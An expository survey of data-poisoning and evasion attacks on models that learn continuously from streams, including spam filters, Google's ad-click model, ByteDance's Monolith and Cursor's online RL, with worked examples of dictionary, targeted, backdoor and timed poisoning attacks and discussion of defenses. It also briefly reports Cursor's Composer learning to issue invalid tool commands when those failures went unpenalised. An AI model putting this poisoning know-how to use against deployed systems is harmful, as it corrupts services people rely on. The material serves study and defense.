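# Adversarial attacks on models that learn from data streams: theory and deployed practice

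## Learning from a data stream and the ways to attack it

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrives over time and has no fixed end. Spam filters, fraud detectors and recommender systems often learn from such streams while they are in use, so today's model differs from last month's. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, through either the inputs it processes or the data it learns from. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns models that stay fixed after training.

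A mail provider's spam filter sorts each incoming message into the inbox or the spam folder, and users correct its mistakes by reporting spam that got through or rescuing legitimate messages. Each correction is a labelled example that the filter learns from. Anyone can send mail to those users, including spammers, so anyone can write some of the filter's training data.

### How the filter updates

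*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes learning from a stream as a loop. The model predicts an answer for a new example. When the true answer arrives later, the learner can measure the error and then uses the example to produce the next model. The true answer may come late or not at all. For example, a user may report a message days after receiving it, or delete it without reporting it.

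The formula that turns the current model and a new example into the next model is the update rule. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write it in its most general form as

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model at time $t$ and $z_t$ is the example that arrives then. Much of the theory of attacks works with one particular rule, online gradient descent. Suppose the filter represents a message as a list $x$ with one entry for every word in its vocabulary, 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. It also keeps a list $w$ of weights, one per word. It adds up the weights of the words present and judges the message to be spam if the total is above zero. The correct label $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the filter's total fits that label. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018),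 in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, give the rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a smaller loss. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps weights from growing large. With the common logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, and no penalty, the rule works out as

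$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t\,\frac{y_t\,x_t}{1+e^{\,y_t\,w_t\cdot x_t}}.$$

Each update changes only the weights of words that occur in the message. The weights go up if users reported the message as spam and down if they marked it as legitimate. The change is large when the filter was wrong and small when it was confident and right. With all weights at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, one spam report adds 0.05 to the weight of every word in the message. If the filter had already given that message a total of 4, the same report would add less than 0.002.

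A filter that updates per example takes this step for each report and can then discard the report, because the weights hold all it needs from the past. Another design keeps a window of recent examples and refits the model to them. If the window holds the last month's reports, a message counts in full for a month and then drops out. Many organisations prefer to retrain from scratch at fixed intervals, discarding the old model and training a new one on stored data. The filter does not change between those dates. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assume such a schedule for SpamBayes, a freely available filter, with an organisation that pools all its users' mail and retrains about once a week. The term online learning covers updates by single examples or small batches, but a filter that retrains weekly also learns from the stream,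 through larger and less frequent updates.

### Concept drift

Operators accept the trouble of updating because mail changes. Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In the formal definition of Gama and colleagues, $p_t(X,y)$ is the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $y$ at time $t$, and drift has occurred between two times if

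$$p_{t_0}(X,y) \neq p_{t_1}(X,y) \quad\text{for some } X.$$

The joint distribution is the product of $p(X)$, how common each input is, and $p(y\mid X)$, how likely each answer is for a given input. Either factor can change without the other.

Researchers usually call a change in $p(X)$ alone virtual drift, although Gama and colleagues list several conflicting uses of the term. For instance, shops send far more newsletters in December, but subscribers want them as much as they did in June. Real drift is a change in $p(y\mid X)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Messages about an undelivered parcel may be mostly genuine one year and mostly scams the next, after fraudsters start imitating couriers.

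A fixed model becomes less accurate under real drift because its weights still reflect the old relation between messages and labels. If the filter learned a weight of −1 for "parcel" when courier mail was legitimate, it keeps subtracting 1 from the score of every parcel scam, however many users complain. Virtual drift doesn't change the correct labels, but it can still reduce accuracy if it brings in many messages of a kind the training data hardly covered.

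Drift also varies in pace. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between the point where it starts and the point where it is complete. A sudden drift has width zero, as when a new spam campaign starts overnight. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share. Gama and colleagues' survey gives the example of a reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes but who returns to the old topic for some time. Some authors count incremental drift separately, because the pattern passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary between old and new. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) illustrates it with payment fraudsters who moved little by little from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. In recurring drift, an earlier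 pattern returns after disappearing, as tax-refund scams do in tax season.

A drift detector signals when incoming data no longer match what the model learned, which helps operators decide when to retrain. It has to distinguish a lasting change from a single odd message, since a filter that adapted to every outlier would fit noise. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) describes detectors that raise a warning at the first signs of drift and an alarm once the drift has taken place. Detecting real drift typically takes labelled data, so a detector for the spam filter would depend on users' reports just as the filter does. The detector reacts to drift regardless of its cause, including adversarial drift, which an attacker deliberately introduces into the stream.

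### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model. Lowd and Meek published the classic attack of this kind on spam filters, the "good word" attack, in 2005, and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) summarises it. The spammer appends common words from ordinary mail to a spam message until they outweigh the suspicious ones. In the filter above, ten added words with a weight of −0.5 each take 5 off the total.

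Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. SpamBayes shows the mechanism well because it works by counting. For each word it computes a raw spam score

$$P_S(\text{word}) = \frac{N_H\,N_S(\text{word})}{N_H\,N_S(\text{word}) + N_S\,N_H(\text{word})},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(\text{word})$ and $N_H(\text{word})$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "agenda" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones. Its score is 0.09, a sign of honest mail. Now an attacker sends 100 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The score rises to 0.67, and every later message about a meeting looks more suspicious than it did before.

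The attack messages in this example were spam, and users were right to report them. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, in which every inserted example carries its correct label. Nelson and colleagues assume throughout that the filter trains on attack messages as spam. They point out that an attacker who could get such messages accepted as legitimate might do more harm, by letting spam into the inbox.

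When a spam filter retrains on the mail it receives, one message can both evade the filter and poison its training data. Lowd and Meek suspected that periodic retraining was the only effective answer to good-word evasion, but retraining also lets an attacker's mail into the training set. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes earlier attacks in which contaminated messages arrived as ordinary mail and became training data at the next retraining. If a provider treats unreported inbox mail as legitimate, spam that gets through and goes unreported also makes the retrained filter more likely to accept similar wording.

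### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, sorts poisoning attacks largely by their aim. The crudest is the availability attack, which makes the model so unreliable overall that people stop using it. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack does this to the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages containing a whole English dictionary, so the filter learns to associate nearly every word with spam and keeps legitimate mail out of the inbox. The user then switches the filter off, which lets the spam in.

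Here, the attacker's strength is the traffic share $\nu$, the fraction of incoming examples that the attacker controls. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, Nelson and colleagues needed 101 attack messages, a $\nu$ of about 0.01, to lower accuracy so much that most users would gain nothing from the filter. The attack is somewhat less practical than that figure suggests. In the version that drew its vocabulary from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, 204 attack messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, and a provider that checked message length could hardly miss them. Nelson and colleagues also trained the filter on the poisoned set all at once, so their tests measure the effect of a single retraining.

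An attacker may instead want to cause one specific error. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam that contains the rival's name, its products and its employees' names, and the filter later puts the real bid in the spam folder. In a test with 20 target messages, an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. Vassilev and colleagues note that general damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures that operators already monitor. A single missing bid barely changes those figures, and Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

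The remaining aim is to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that the model gives a certain answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern and otherwise behaves normally. Gu and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 as BadNets, using small patches on images as triggers, and *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* applies it to email. A spammer might put an odd phrase in messages that accomplices mark as "not spam", then use the same phrase in real spam months later. The attacker needs access twice, during training to plant the trigger and during use to show it. Anyone who can send mail to a filter that learns from its users has the access needed for the second step, and often for the first.

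Zhang and colleagues turn such aims into quantities that an attacker can minimise. For a backdoor, the quantity is the model's loss on the special examples, with labels the attacker chooses. For general damage, it is the negative of the distance from a good model, so a smaller value means a worse filter. It can also be the distance to a complete model that the attacker has picked in advance, which they call a "targeted" attack, in a different sense from the contractor's. To each quantity they add the cost of altering the data, because even an attacker with a thousand accounts has to pay for them.

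### What changes when the target keeps learning

Suppose two messages each contain only the word "invoice", and one is spam while the other is legitimate. A filter that fits both at once with the logistic loss gives the word a weight of zero, whatever their order. With online gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to about −0.12 if the spam comes first, and it ends at about +0.12 if the legitimate message comes first. The filter therefore favours the label of whichever message came last.

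An attacker can therefore gain by timing alone, but the number of options makes good timing hard to find. An attacker who may alter 10 messages in a stream of 1,000 has more than $10^{23}$ sets of positions to choose from. Wang and Chaudhuri narrow the search to simple patterns. In one, the attacker alters a consecutive block of messages. In another, the attacker alters a run of early messages to teach the model something false, then alters messages at regular intervals to keep the model from unlearning it.

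Each poisoned example also alters every later model, because each model is the starting point of the next. The influence of message $i$ on the weights at a later time $t$ is a product with one factor for each update in between:

$$J_{t-1}\,J_{t-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,B_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is the direct effect of message $i$ on the weights immediately after it, and each $J_s$ measures how much of a small change in the weights before update $s$ carries over to the weights after it. The $J$ factors determine whether the poison fades. Under plain online gradient descent with no penalty term, a word's weight changes only when a message contains that word, so if the attacker corrupts the weight of a rare surname, the damage lasts at least until the surname appears again. A penalty on large weights would reduce the damage a little with every message.

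The attacker can also watch the effect and adjust, whereas someone who poisons a fixed training set gets no second attempt. A spammer with an account at the same provider can send test messages to it, see which folder they land in and change the next batch. Zhang and colleagues formalise a much better-informed attacker, who knows the update rule and sees the current model but knows neither the future messages nor their distribution. At each step this attacker estimates what is likely to arrive, plans several moves ahead, makes only the first move, and plans again once the filter has updated.

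Whether the damage has to last is a matter of what the attacker is after, and Wang and Chaudhuri draw the main distinction in the field along that line. A semi-online attack aims only at the model that exists when the stream ends. If $f(w)$ measures how well a model with weights $w$ suits the attacker, the aim is to make $f(w_T)$ as large as possible, where $T$ is the length of the stream. This fits a provider that trains a filter on a stream and then ships the final version. A fully online attack aims at performance throughout the stream, and the quantity to maximise is

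$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t).$$

It fits a filter that sorts mail while it learns, where a bad week does harm even if the filter recovers afterwards.

In both cases Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter up to $K$ examples of the clean stream, which is the data the model would have received without an attack. Their attacker is white-box, meaning that it knows the model, its update rule and its defences, and it also sees the whole stream in advance. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) keeps the two names but changes the definitions, and its attackers insert examples instead of altering them. The semi-online attacker still sees the whole stream and may insert anywhere, while the fully online attacker sees only what has arrived so far and may insert only at positions fixed beforehand. A fully online attack is therefore harder in the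 later paper than in the earlier one, and results about the two are not interchangeable. Both Wang and Chaudhuri and Zhang and colleagues draw the clean stream from a single distribution that never changes, so their models leave out the drift that makes operators update in the first place.

### Two views of constant updating

One view is that constant updating exposes a model to attack, because every update lets outsiders' data change the model, and an attacker who sees the result can improve the next attempt. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors to follow drift in the plant's signals, and an attacker who feeds in fake sensor readings during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack.

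The other view is that operators can defend a system that updates, because they can screen each example before it reaches the model, and clean data can later repair some of the damage from examples that get through. Wang and colleagues found that screening was highly effective when the classification problem was easy, but less effective when the classes were hard to separate.

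## How deployed models are updated, and why most research attacks fixed ones

Operators update deployed models at different intervals. A recommender's predictions may reflect a user's click within about a minute, while a mail filter may take a week to incorporate new data. The interval matters to an attacker because poisoned data does no harm until the operator deploys the updated model.

### Learning from each click

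*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that Google then used to estimate how likely a user was to click an ad in the search results. The estimates helped decide which ads appeared, in what order and at what price. The model had billions of weights, made many billions of predictions a day, and received new clicks through a streaming service. It was a logistic regression, like the spam filter above, and it needed each training example only once.

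Its update rule, FTRL-Proximal, chooses the next weights by

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\left(g_{1:t}\cdot w + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s\lVert w-w_s\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1\right).$$

Here $g_{1:t}$ is the sum of all gradients so far, and each $\sigma_s$ sets how strongly the rule keeps the new model close to the earlier model $w_s$. If $\lambda_1$ is zero, the rule produces the same weights as online gradient descent. A positive $\lambda_1$ keeps a weight at zero until the evidence for its feature passes a threshold, which saves memory. The attack theory for online gradient descent therefore covers a rule closely related to one that Google ran at full scale.

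Google also gave each weight its own learning rate,

$$\eta_{t,i} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta+\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}},$$

where $g_{s,i}$ is the gradient for weight $i$ at step $s$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The rate falls as a feature builds up a history. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and gradients of size 0.5, it is 0.067 when a feature first appears and 0.002 at its ten-thousandth appearance. McMahan and colleagues measured the benefit by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. Separate learning rates cut the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 11.2%, and they regard a cut of 1% as large. On the figures above, though, a fake click moves the weight of a brand-new feature about 34 times as far as that of the established one.

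In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. To save memory, the engineers tested a filter that admits a feature only after it has occurred more than $n$ times. The filter would also make an attack slightly harder, but with $n$ at 1 or 2 it would hardly hinder someone who can repeat a click.

A model can train on every example without users getting a new version after each one. Google copied its trained models to many data centres, and those copies made the predictions. McMahan and colleagues write that the model had to update quickly as clicks came in, but they give no update interval.

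ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published its model update intervals. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that trains first on stored history and then, once in service, on live actions such as clicks and likes. A program matches each action to the features of the item the user saw. Some actions, such as purchases, may come days later, so the program keeps the features on disk until then. The matched examples train one copy of the model, while a separate copy serves predictions to users.

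Each user and each item has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and about once a minute the system sends the serving copy the embeddings that have changed. It sends the weights of the neural network that all users share once a day, when traffic is lowest. Liu and colleagues chose this schedule because a full model takes up several terabytes and the shared weights change slowly. They estimate that 100,000 changed embeddings a minute come to about 400 megabytes. Within minutes, fake likes for one video could therefore affect how the system recommends it, but any effect on the shared weights could take a day to reach users.

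Liu and colleagues tested whether frequent updates improve a model's predictions, using a week of ad clicks published by Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data and streamed the other two. Without further updates the model had an average AUC of about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66%, and updating every half hour to 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. That gain is far larger, but Liu and colleagues don't say how old the batch-trained model used for comparison was, so an operator who wants to slow updates down for safety can't tell from the live test how much of the gain depends on updating every minute.

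ByteDance also backs up the training copy once a day. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent backups, but they saw almost no loss of quality when a failed machine restarted from parameters up to a day old. In their calculation, though, only one machine in 1,000 fails every ten days, so the result gives little idea of how much quality would be lost by rolling back a whole poisoned model.

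### Frequent retraining

Some products that learn "online" or in "real time" actually retrain in quick succession. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept. The method is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

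$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The calculation behind each update is valid only for data the current model produced. Cursor therefore has to release a version, collect users' reactions to it and train the next version on them. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

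Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe an update cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens, the units of text a language model processes. They need large batches because the feedback is noisy. They also test each new version and release it only if it shows no significant regressions. Minute-by-minute updates leave much less time for such tests, though tests of overall quality could still miss poisoning aimed at one narrow case.

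When Cursor trained Composer, it at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model was therefore never penalised for those commands, and it began to issue them on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and scoring them as failures. No attacker was involved, but the episode matters for defences because it shows that a rule for discarding data can itself change what a model learns.

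Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their schedule unusual. They say most other providers of language models train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model only every few months.

Security products fall along this range, although Nelson and colleagues only assumed the weekly schedule for SpamBayes. Wang and colleagues name malware detection as a field where classifiers learn incrementally from new data. Labels may take longer to reach a fraud filter than a mail filter, because a cardholder may not notice a false charge until the monthly statement arrives.

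Three formulas separate these practices:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = F(\theta_k, B_k), \qquad \theta_k = A(D_k).$$

The first is the per-example update rule given earlier. Cursor's models start from the current weights and learn from a large batch $B_k$. A filter that retrains from scratch depends only on the stored data $D_k$, so an operator who finds poisoned messages can delete them before the next retraining and remove their effect. In the other two cases, deleting the data does not undo the damage to the weights.

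The update schedule also limits how often an attacker can see the result of an attempt. An attacker who tests the live product can see up to 1,440 versions a day if the operator updates every minute, 12 to 16 a day on Tab's schedule, four or five a day on Composer's, and one a week on the schedule assumed for SpamBayes.

### Why research prefers fixed models

Researchers who study attacks on data streams say that most adversarial research deals with models that don't keep learning. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, write that a large literature covers attacks on trained models, and that most poisoning research lets the attacker act only once, before training starts. They find only a few studies that treat poisoning as a truly online problem. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most work on poisoning assumes all the data is available in advance. In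 network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises two earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change. These are judgements rather than counts of papers, and the researchers had reason to present their own subject as neglected, but the judgements agree across several years and fields.

Researchers usually attack fixed models, partly because the results are easy to compare. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual standard, under which a network is robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of test examples correctly after an attacker has modified them. Two groups with the same model and test set can check each other's figures. When a model learns from a stream, the result also depends on the order of the examples, the update schedule and the timing of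 the attack, so the groups would have to agree on these too.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) found the same preference in research on Android malware, including their own earlier work. The reasons they give are that many researchers don't know how ignoring time distorts their results, and that accounting for time complicates the evaluation and rules out comparison by the usual headline scores.

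Pendlebury and colleagues then measured the distortion on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers commonly use ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Some of the training apps are then newer than the test apps, so the classifier learns about malware families it couldn't yet have met in real use. The team compared this with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags.

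| Classifier | Cross-validation | Training on the past only |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, a linear model | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, based on which functions in an app call which others | 0.83 | 0.32 |

To keep comparison possible, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a score called the area under time (AUT), which averages performance over the months of the test. The first and last months count half as much as the others. If $m_k$ is the F1 score in month $k$ and the test lasts $N$ months, the score is

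$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}m_N}{N-1}.$$

This measure gives 0.6 to a classifier whose F1 score falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.3. A deep-learning classifier came first with 0.64, ahead of DREBIN with 0.58 and MaMaDroid with 0.32. Comparing the best scores in the original papers was repeatable but would have wrongly put MaMaDroid first, partly because 86% of the apps in its original test set were malware.

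*TESSERACT* measures the accuracy that classifiers lose. It did not simulate attacks on them, so it does not show how well an attack carries over from one month's model to the next. The extended edition (2024) reports that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time, so an attack that a researcher tests against one version may work better or worse against the next.

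Timestamped data is available, so a shortage of it explains only part of the focus on fixed models. Pendlebury and colleagues drew on AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 8.5 million timestamped apps, and Criteo's ad clicks are in chronological order. Yet Margiotta and colleagues studied streams but ran their real-data experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs with no meaningful order in time.

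Dated data has its own drawbacks. Extracting features from all of AndroZoo would have taken Pendlebury and colleagues up to three years on their machines, so they used a sample. They also stopped at the end of 2016, partly because antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious. A deployed malware filter needs labels sooner, so even a careful experiment on dated apps uses more reliable labels than the filter would have had at the time.

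### Gradients and real attackers

Fixed models also make the attacker's calculation easier. A researcher who knows the weights can compute which small change to an input raises the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat the process on the same model. Poisoning a stream is harder to plan because, as Margiotta and colleagues point out, the attacker has to predict both the coming data and the models that will result from it. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the data is generated can find the best plan only in simple cases.

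However, their results suggest that this difficulty is not a major obstacle. They compared an attacker who knows the whole future stream with a greedy one who looks only one update ahead. After tuning, the greedy attack could be as effective, and it needed little computation. But it required knowing the model's current weights, which an outsider seldom does.

The preference for gradients has a more basic problem if attackers don't use them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff of Meta, the security firm Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence, argues that they don't. It contrasts the many papers on powerful algorithmic attacks with what it calls abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to network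 intrusion detectors, for which it considers blind changes to traffic the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model. Part of the evidence in the 2022 paper is a set of 100 phishing pages built to evade detection, which can't establish how attackers poison models.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reasonable answer to this criticism. Its attack searches for which positions in an input to change and what values to put there, using gradients to find promising changes. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may not work this way, and models them as making random changes and keeping the best. On that view, gradients reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Against a model that changes every few minutes, though, earlier attempts may no longer be a good guide to later ones.

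### Access to production systems

Most researchers can't experiment on a company's live pipeline. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* notes that intrusion detectors aren't built for outsiders to query and that a real attacker can't see their gradients. Academics without an industry partner face much the same barrier. But ByteDance's own engineers tested Monolith on live traffic, and the 2025 malware study examined a detector in production. Both cases suggest that the barrier is more about permission than technique, so work on live systems depends largely on what their operators want studied.

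Operators have not shown much urgency about attacks on machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most had yet to address such attacks and lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. A sample this small is better for describing these gaps than for measuring how common they are across industry.

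*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), by Kathrin Grosse and co-authors, surveys practitioners quantitatively because little was known about machine learning security in practice. It cites a study by Mirsky and colleagues in which 22 organisations regarded 24 of 33 offensive uses of AI as significant threats. That figure mostly reflects fear of attackers who use AI, which Grosse's survey does not cover, so it is weak evidence that companies worry about poisoning. Practitioners' doubts have nonetheless influenced researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a 2022 seminar that opened with Grosse's talk on another survey of practitioners, whose title begins "Why do so?"

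A lack of urgency about attacks is easy to justify when only employees can use a model and it trains on the company's own records, because outsiders have few ways to influence it. Users of a recommender such as Monolith can't see its weights, but they supply new training data with every like, so the same lack of urgency is much harder to justify.

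## The case that continual updating makes a model easier to corrupt

When an operator trains a model only once, training usually shuffles any poisoned examples among the clean data. When a model learns from a stream, an attacker can choose what to send and when to send it as the model changes. Four papers published between 2018 and 2023 develop attacks that exploit this difference. But clean data also keeps arriving and undoes some of the damage.

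### Why an attacker has to reinforce the poison

Suppose the spam filter keeps a running estimate $\theta$ of how likely mail from one small company is to be spam. A spam report counts as $z=1$, and a message that the user keeps counts as $z=0$. After each message the filter moves a tenth of the way towards the newest value:

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.1\,(z-\theta).$$

The company sends only honest mail, so the clean stream is all zeros and $\theta$ starts at 0. Then a competitor uses fake accounts to report the company's messages as spam. The first report raises $\theta$ to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After $n$ reports in a row, $\theta$ is $1-0.9^n$, so it takes 22 reports to reach 0.90.

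If the competitor stops there, each message that an honest user keeps multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. Seven such messages reduce it from about 0.90 to 0.43, and 22 reduce it to below 0.09. After the first seven, the competitor would need 17 more fake reports to return $\theta$ to 0.90, because at that level a fake report adds only 0.01, while an honest verdict subtracts 0.09. Holding $\theta$ there takes nine fake reports for every honest verdict, a traffic share $\nu$ of 0.9. In general, if a fraction $\nu$ of the company's messages draw fake reports at random times, $\theta$ fluctuates around $\nu$.

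A careful competitor would aim only to keep $\theta$ above 0.5, if that is enough for the filter to put the company's mail in the spam folder. Making 22 fake reports in a row keeps the mail there for 21 consecutive updates. If the competitor instead makes eight reports at the start and saves the other 14 for moments when one more honest verdict would take $\theta$ below 0.5, the mail stays there for 28 updates. Even then, more than half of the verdicts after the first eight have to be fake.

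The best timing also depends on the competitor's aim. Suppose the competitor can report 22 messages in a stream of 100. In a semi-online attack, where only the final model matters, the competitor does best to report the last 22, which leaves $\theta$ at 0.90. The effect of reporting the first 22 would have almost disappeared by the end. In a fully online attack, the competitor may want the largest sum of $\theta$ over all 100 updates. Reporting the first 22 messages gives a sum of 22.0, and reporting the last 22 gives 13.9, because late reports raise $\theta$ for fewer updates.

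### Choosing which examples to alter

Wang and Chaudhuri study the same choice for a linear classifier with many weights. If $S_{\text{train}}$ is the clean stream and $S$ is the stream after the attack, the semi-online attacker has to solve

$$\max_{S}\; f(w_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\setminus S_{\text{train}}|\le K,$$

where $w_T$ is the model that online gradient descent produces from $S$. The constraint allows at most $K$ changed examples. A fully online attacker maximises $\sum_t f(w_t)$ under the same constraint. All features must stay between −1 and 1, so the attacker can't swing the model with one enormous example.

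The attacker needs to know how a small change to example $x_i$ would affect a later model. By the chain rule, the effect on $f(w_t)$ is the gradient of $f$ at $w_t$ times the product $J_{t-1}\cdots J_{i+1}\,B_i$ introduced earlier. For the logistic loss with a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the factor $J_s$, which measures how much of a change survives update $s$, is

$$J_s=(1-c\,\eta_s)\,I-\eta_s\,p_s(1-p_s)\,x_s x_s^{\top},$$

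where $p_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $s$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is. Suppose an attacker has shifted the weights of ten words by the same small amount, and a later message consists of exactly those words. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, that message removes 25% of the shift if the filter was undecided about it. If the filter had already given it a total of 4 for the correct label, the message removes less than 2%. Clean data therefore repairs the model slowly where the model is already confident.

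Wang and Chaudhuri compute these products backwards from the last model, using each one to compute the product for the preceding example. One pass gives the gradient for every position in the stream and takes on the order of $Td^2$ operations for $T$ examples with $d$ features. With 400 examples and 50 features, that is about a million operations, few enough for any laptop.

The attacker wants the model to make more errors, but tiny changes don't alter the error count, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and Chaudhuri instead use the logistic loss on a separate validation set. Maximising this loss directly can leave the search stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so they flip the validation set's labels and search for the stream that makes the model fit the flipped labels best.

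They then compare three ways of choosing which examples in the stream to alter. The Incremental Attack repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient and changes it a little, until it has altered $K$ examples. It is slow and can settle on a poor solution. The Interval Attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive examples, optimises each block and keeps the best one. The Teach-and-Reinforce Attack alters the first $\alpha K$ examples and spreads the remaining changes evenly over the rest of the stream. With a stream of 400 examples, $K=40$ and $\alpha=0.25$, it alters the first 10 examples and then every 13th.

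The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets: handwritten digits (1 against 7), pictures of sandals and boots, the Spambase collection of emails, and a synthetic set of points in two clusters. Wang and Chaudhuri averaged the results over 8 runs. The model started from a classifier trained on separate clean data and was more than 90% accurate without an attack. They also varied how quickly the learning rate fell, which affected where the Interval Attack made most of its changes:

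| Learning rate | Semi-online attack | Fully online attack |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start |
| Slow decay, proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start |
| Fast decay, proportional to $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The constant learning rate gives the same pattern as the company's mail. Under fast decay, the learning rate for the 400th example is 1/400 of the rate for the first, so changing a late example hardly moves the weights, whatever the attacker's goal. Under slow decay, it is 1/20. The learning rates in Google's ad model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times a feature had appeared, which is close to slow decay.

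The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, while Teach-and-Reinforce was the best overall at causing damage throughout the stream. The best amount of early teaching varied with the data. In fully online attacks under slow decay, spreading all the changes evenly usually worked best on the image datasets, but making three-quarters of them at the start worked best on Spambase and the synthetic points.

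Wang and Chaudhuri also tried two cruder attacks, one that flipped labels and one that ignored the order of the data when computing its poison. Neither did as well as the best attack designed for the stream. The gradient-based attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the synthetic points. Semi-online attacks succeeded more easily than fully online ones, and models with fast decay were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a model is easier to corrupt when it depends heavily on only a few examples.

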